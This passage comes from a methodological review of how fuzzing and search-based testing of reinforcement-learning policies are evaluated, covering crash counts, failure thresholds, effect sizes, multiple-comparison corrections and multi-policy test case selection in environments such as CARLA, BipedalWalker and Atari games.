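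Which method finds more crashes can depend on the version of the code used. Using the original code, He et al. reported 658 crashes in BipedalWalker for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz. In the later benchmark, with the same environment and number of hours, MDPFuzz found about 12 times as many crashes as CureFuzz.

Results from different studies that use CARLA may not be comparable at all. Pang and colleagues count only collisions as failures, whereas Kang and colleagues also count a car that hasn't reached its destination after 200 steps. The two teams also tested different policies, and Pang and colleagues described each test case with 406 numbers, while Kang and colleagues used 66.

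When the oracle is a reward threshold, the failure rate depends on where the tester sets it. Gross and colleagues' Coin Collector agents with a shared network fail in 8.6% of random episodes when the threshold is the 5% quantile, but in at most 0.04% when it is two standard deviations below the mean. The threshold can also change how methods rank. If one search finds 50 slightly bad episodes and another finds ten disastrous ones, the first finds more failures under a lenient threshold, but the second finds more under a strict one. A tester can check for this without running more simulations by recounting the failures at several thresholds.

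### What counts as one observation

Random searches differ from run to run, so a comparison needs repetitions. Gross and colleagues repeated each experiment 25 times with 1,000 episodes, for up to 25,000 episodes per method. These episodes are not independent. In a genetic algorithm, each generation descends from the best two test cases of the previous one, so a single lucky start can produce hundreds of similar failures. If one repetition finds 200 failures this way and the other 24 find none, the 200 failures amount to one lucky repetition out of 25.

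To compare rewards, Gross and colleagues therefore take one average from each repetition and test 25 averages against 25 others. For failures, however, they pool the episodes from all the repetitions and apply Fisher's exact test, which assumes that the episodes are independent. The episodes within a DisQ repetition also share one calibrated threshold, so the published results probably overstate the statistical significance of differences in failure rates. Comparing 25 failure rates, one per repetition, with 25 others would be safer.

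A significance test tells the tester whether chance could easily explain a difference, but not how large the difference is. For that, Gross and colleagues use the Vargha–Delaney effect size, Â₁₂. It is the probability that a randomly chosen repetition of one method has a higher result than a randomly chosen repetition of the other, with ties counting half:

Â₁₂ = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

Suppose method X finds 12, 15 and 20 failures in three repetitions, and method Y finds 10, 14 and 15. X's 12 is higher than one of Y's results, its 15 is higher than two and ties with one, and its 20 is higher than all three. Counting the tie as half, X is higher in 6.5 of the nine pairs, so Â₁₂ is 0.72. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. When the methods are compared on average reward instead of failures, lower values are better, so a tester looks for an Â₁₂ near 0.

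The effect size Â₁₂ measures how consistently one method beats another but not by how much, so a paper should also report the raw difference. In the zombie game with separate networks, the genetic algorithm with DisQ had an Â₁₂ of 0.87 against random testing, conventionally a large effect. But the average rewards were −449.83 and −451.03, a difference of 0.3%, which is too small to matter to a developer.

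Testing many hypotheses at once makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% level, 20 comparisons between equally good methods will produce one "significant" difference on average. To guard against this, the tester can use the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only 0.01 counts as significant. The procedure stops at 0.03, so 0.04 doesn't count even though it is below its own limit.

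Gross and colleagues apply this correction separately to each of the 16 teams of agents. If no method had an effect on any team, the chance of at least one false positive across the 16 teams could be as high as 56%. Most of their main results have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant under a stricter correction, but readers should be wary of isolated results that are barely significant.

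Kang and colleagues ran five repetitions, too few for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to find a significant difference in any single environment. The test compares paired results, and with five pairs its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625. The team gives one overall ranking per measure, which suggests that they pooled the environments. In the ranking for crashes, MDPFuzz is significantly ahead of every other method. The evidence is much weaker in CARLA alone. MDPFuzz leads QDFuzz there by 96 crashes, about the standard error of that difference, so another five runs might easily reverse the order.

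### When two measures disagree

Good statistics don't help a tester decide what to measure. In Coin Collector with a shared network, Gross and colleagues' two measures led to opposite conclusions.

| Method | Average reward | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 21.41 | 0.086 |
| Random testing with DisQ | 23.56 | 0.132 |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.71 | 0.153 |
| Genetic algorithm with DisQ | 27.55 | 0.250 |

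Every method had a higher failure rate than random testing, but the agents also earned a higher average reward in the selected episodes, so every method did worse by that measure. Both results can occur if the selected episodes include more very bad ones and more very good ones. For example, if every failure had scored 0, the passing episodes would have averaged about 23 under random testing and 37 under the genetic algorithm with DisQ.

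The failure rate is the more relevant measure for finding failures, because a good episode doesn't make up for a bad one. But there are many ties at the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would turn the whole tied group into passes and might change the order of the methods. Gross and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 3.55 for the last row, which is the odds of failure (0.250/0.750) divided by the odds under random testing (0.086/0.914). The failure rate itself is only 2.9 times as high, so reading the odds ratio as a ratio of rates would overstate the effect.

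Kang and colleagues' benchmark has similar reversals. They grouped the crashes by the path the car or robot took, using Bartlett and colleagues' clustering method. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest groups, two on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. Two is the lowest number the method can return, so MDPFuzz's crashes may all have been of one kind.

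They also ranked the methods by how useful their crashes were for repair. For each method, they retrained a copy of the BipedalWalker policy on the same amount of crash data, then searched for crashes again. The table shows how the number of crashes changed under the same search method and under random testing.

| Source of the crashes used in retraining | Change in crashes, same method | Change in crashes, random testing |
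|---|---|---|
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% |

Kang and colleagues credit QDFuzz with the largest gain in robustness based on tests that used each method to evaluate its own repair. When QDFuzz was used to test all the repairs, the policy retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes improved most, by 79.5%. Random testing is the fairest measure here because it samples ordinary starts without favouring any region. It found more crashes after the QDFuzz repair than before it. By the same measure, the SeqDivFuzz repair was the best, although SeqDivFuzz had found only 97 crashes in this environment. All six methods found fewer crashes after the SeqDivFuzz repair. This evidence comes from only one policy in one environment.

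Another measure showed little difference between the methods. The team trained monitors to recognise the last 25 steps before a crash, and the monitors were usually more than 95% accurate, even on crashes from a method they had never seen. A robot that is about to fall is probably already tilting, so the task may be too easy to distinguish useful crashes from useless ones.

### One policy or several

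Repeating a search 25 times on one policy shows how the method performs on that policy, but not how it would perform on another policy trained the same way. Gross and colleagues ran two experiments using random testing with DisQ on two Simple Spread agents that shared a network trained for 100 million steps. The failure rate was 5.5% in one experiment, not significantly above the 5% baseline, and 7.7% in the other, a highly significant improvement. The difference may come from separately trained networks or from chance in setting DisQ's threshold. In either case, 25 repetitions were not enough to settle whether DisQ helps in this setting.

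The comparison of fuzzers by Kang and colleagues is also limited because it tests only one policy per environment. It excludes multi-agent methods such as MASTest because their goals and measures differ too much, so its ranking can't guide the choice of a method for testing a multi-agent team.

Betten and colleagues' method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), uses many policies at once to select test cases that are hard for policies in general. Developers can reuse these cases when they train a new version of a policy. Most searches instead produce cases that defeat one particular policy, and these may no longer be relevant after retraining.

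MPTCS takes candidate test cases from any search and runs each one with a set of policies. A case's difficulty is the share of policies that fail it, except that a case they all fail scores zero because it may be unsolvable. For example, a case that 12 of 15 policies fail scores 0.8. The method then sorts the cases into a grid, much as MAP-Elites does, and keeps the most difficult one in each cell. One axis measures how differently the policies behave from the case's starting state, and the other measures how uncertain they are about their first action.

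The team tried this on simplified versions of four Atari games (Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders). They trained more than 100 policies per game, ranked them by reward and assigned the best ones alternately to a set for selecting cases and a set for evaluating them. A policy failed a test if its game ended within the first ten steps. The table shows how often 20 evaluation policies failed cases that MDPFuzz had generated against a single policy, and how much the failure rate rose when 15 policies were used to select the cases.

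| Game | Failure rate, selected with one policy | Increase with 15 policies | Generated cases that some policy solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | about 5 points | 74.3% |
| Breakout | 23.5% | about 17 points | 62.6% |
| Seaquest | 49.8% | about 10 points | 89.0% |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | about 6 points | 38.3% |

When a genetic algorithm generated the cases and used the difficulty score as its goal, the increases were about 23, 15, 14 and 6 points.

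The single-policy column shows that in Space Invaders, a case that defeats one policy also defeats most of the others, so testing one policy reveals a good deal about them all. In Breakout, such a case defeats fewer than a quarter of the others. A paper that compares search methods on one Breakout policy may therefore mostly measure how well each method finds weaknesses specific to that policy.

Using more policies requires proportionally more simulation but brings less and less benefit. The highest possible score with m policies is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.93 for 15 and 0.95 for 20. Two policies bring no clear gain over one, because they can select only cases that one policy fails and the other passes.

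The grid made the suites more varied in three of the four games than simply keeping the 2,500 most difficult cases did. With the grid, the evaluation policies encountered about 50% more distinct situations per case in Asterix and Seaquest and about 13 times as many in Space Invaders, but slightly fewer in Breakout. With the simple selection, a single evaluation policy accounted for 91% of all the passes in Asterix, so those cases may reflect what one unusual policy can do more than difficulty in general.

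### Judging solvability by the policies at hand

Betten and colleagues fix all the random events, so a pass by any policy proves that a case is solvable. MPTCS discards the cases that every policy fails, although some are probably solvable and expose a weakness that all the policies share. Shared weaknesses are likely because the team trained all its policies with the same algorithm and script. If none of the policies had learned to dodge an enemy coming from behind, for example, the suite would contain no cases that require it and would not reveal the same weakness in a new policy.

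The suite is therefore better for showing that a policy lacks a skill other policies have than for showing that it is safe. Using selection policies trained with different methods would reduce this problem. Adding a planner or a backtracking search would also help, because either can sometimes find a solution that no policy has learned.

Kang and colleagues' filter has the same weakness, with only one judge per environment. Their CARLA judge fails 2.5% of random tests, and the filter doesn't count any crash that the judge shares with the tested policy. The filter can also overcount failures in CARLA, because runs from the same start can differ and the judge may have survived by luck.

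Developers can at least keep the unsolved cases in a separate list and run every new policy on them. In Space Invaders, that list would hold more than 60% of the cases MDPFuzz generated. Many of them are surely impossible to pass, because the first ten steps leave little time to escape. But if a sixteenth policy passed a case that the first 15 had failed, the case's difficulty would rise from 0 to 15/16, making it one of the hardest in the suite.
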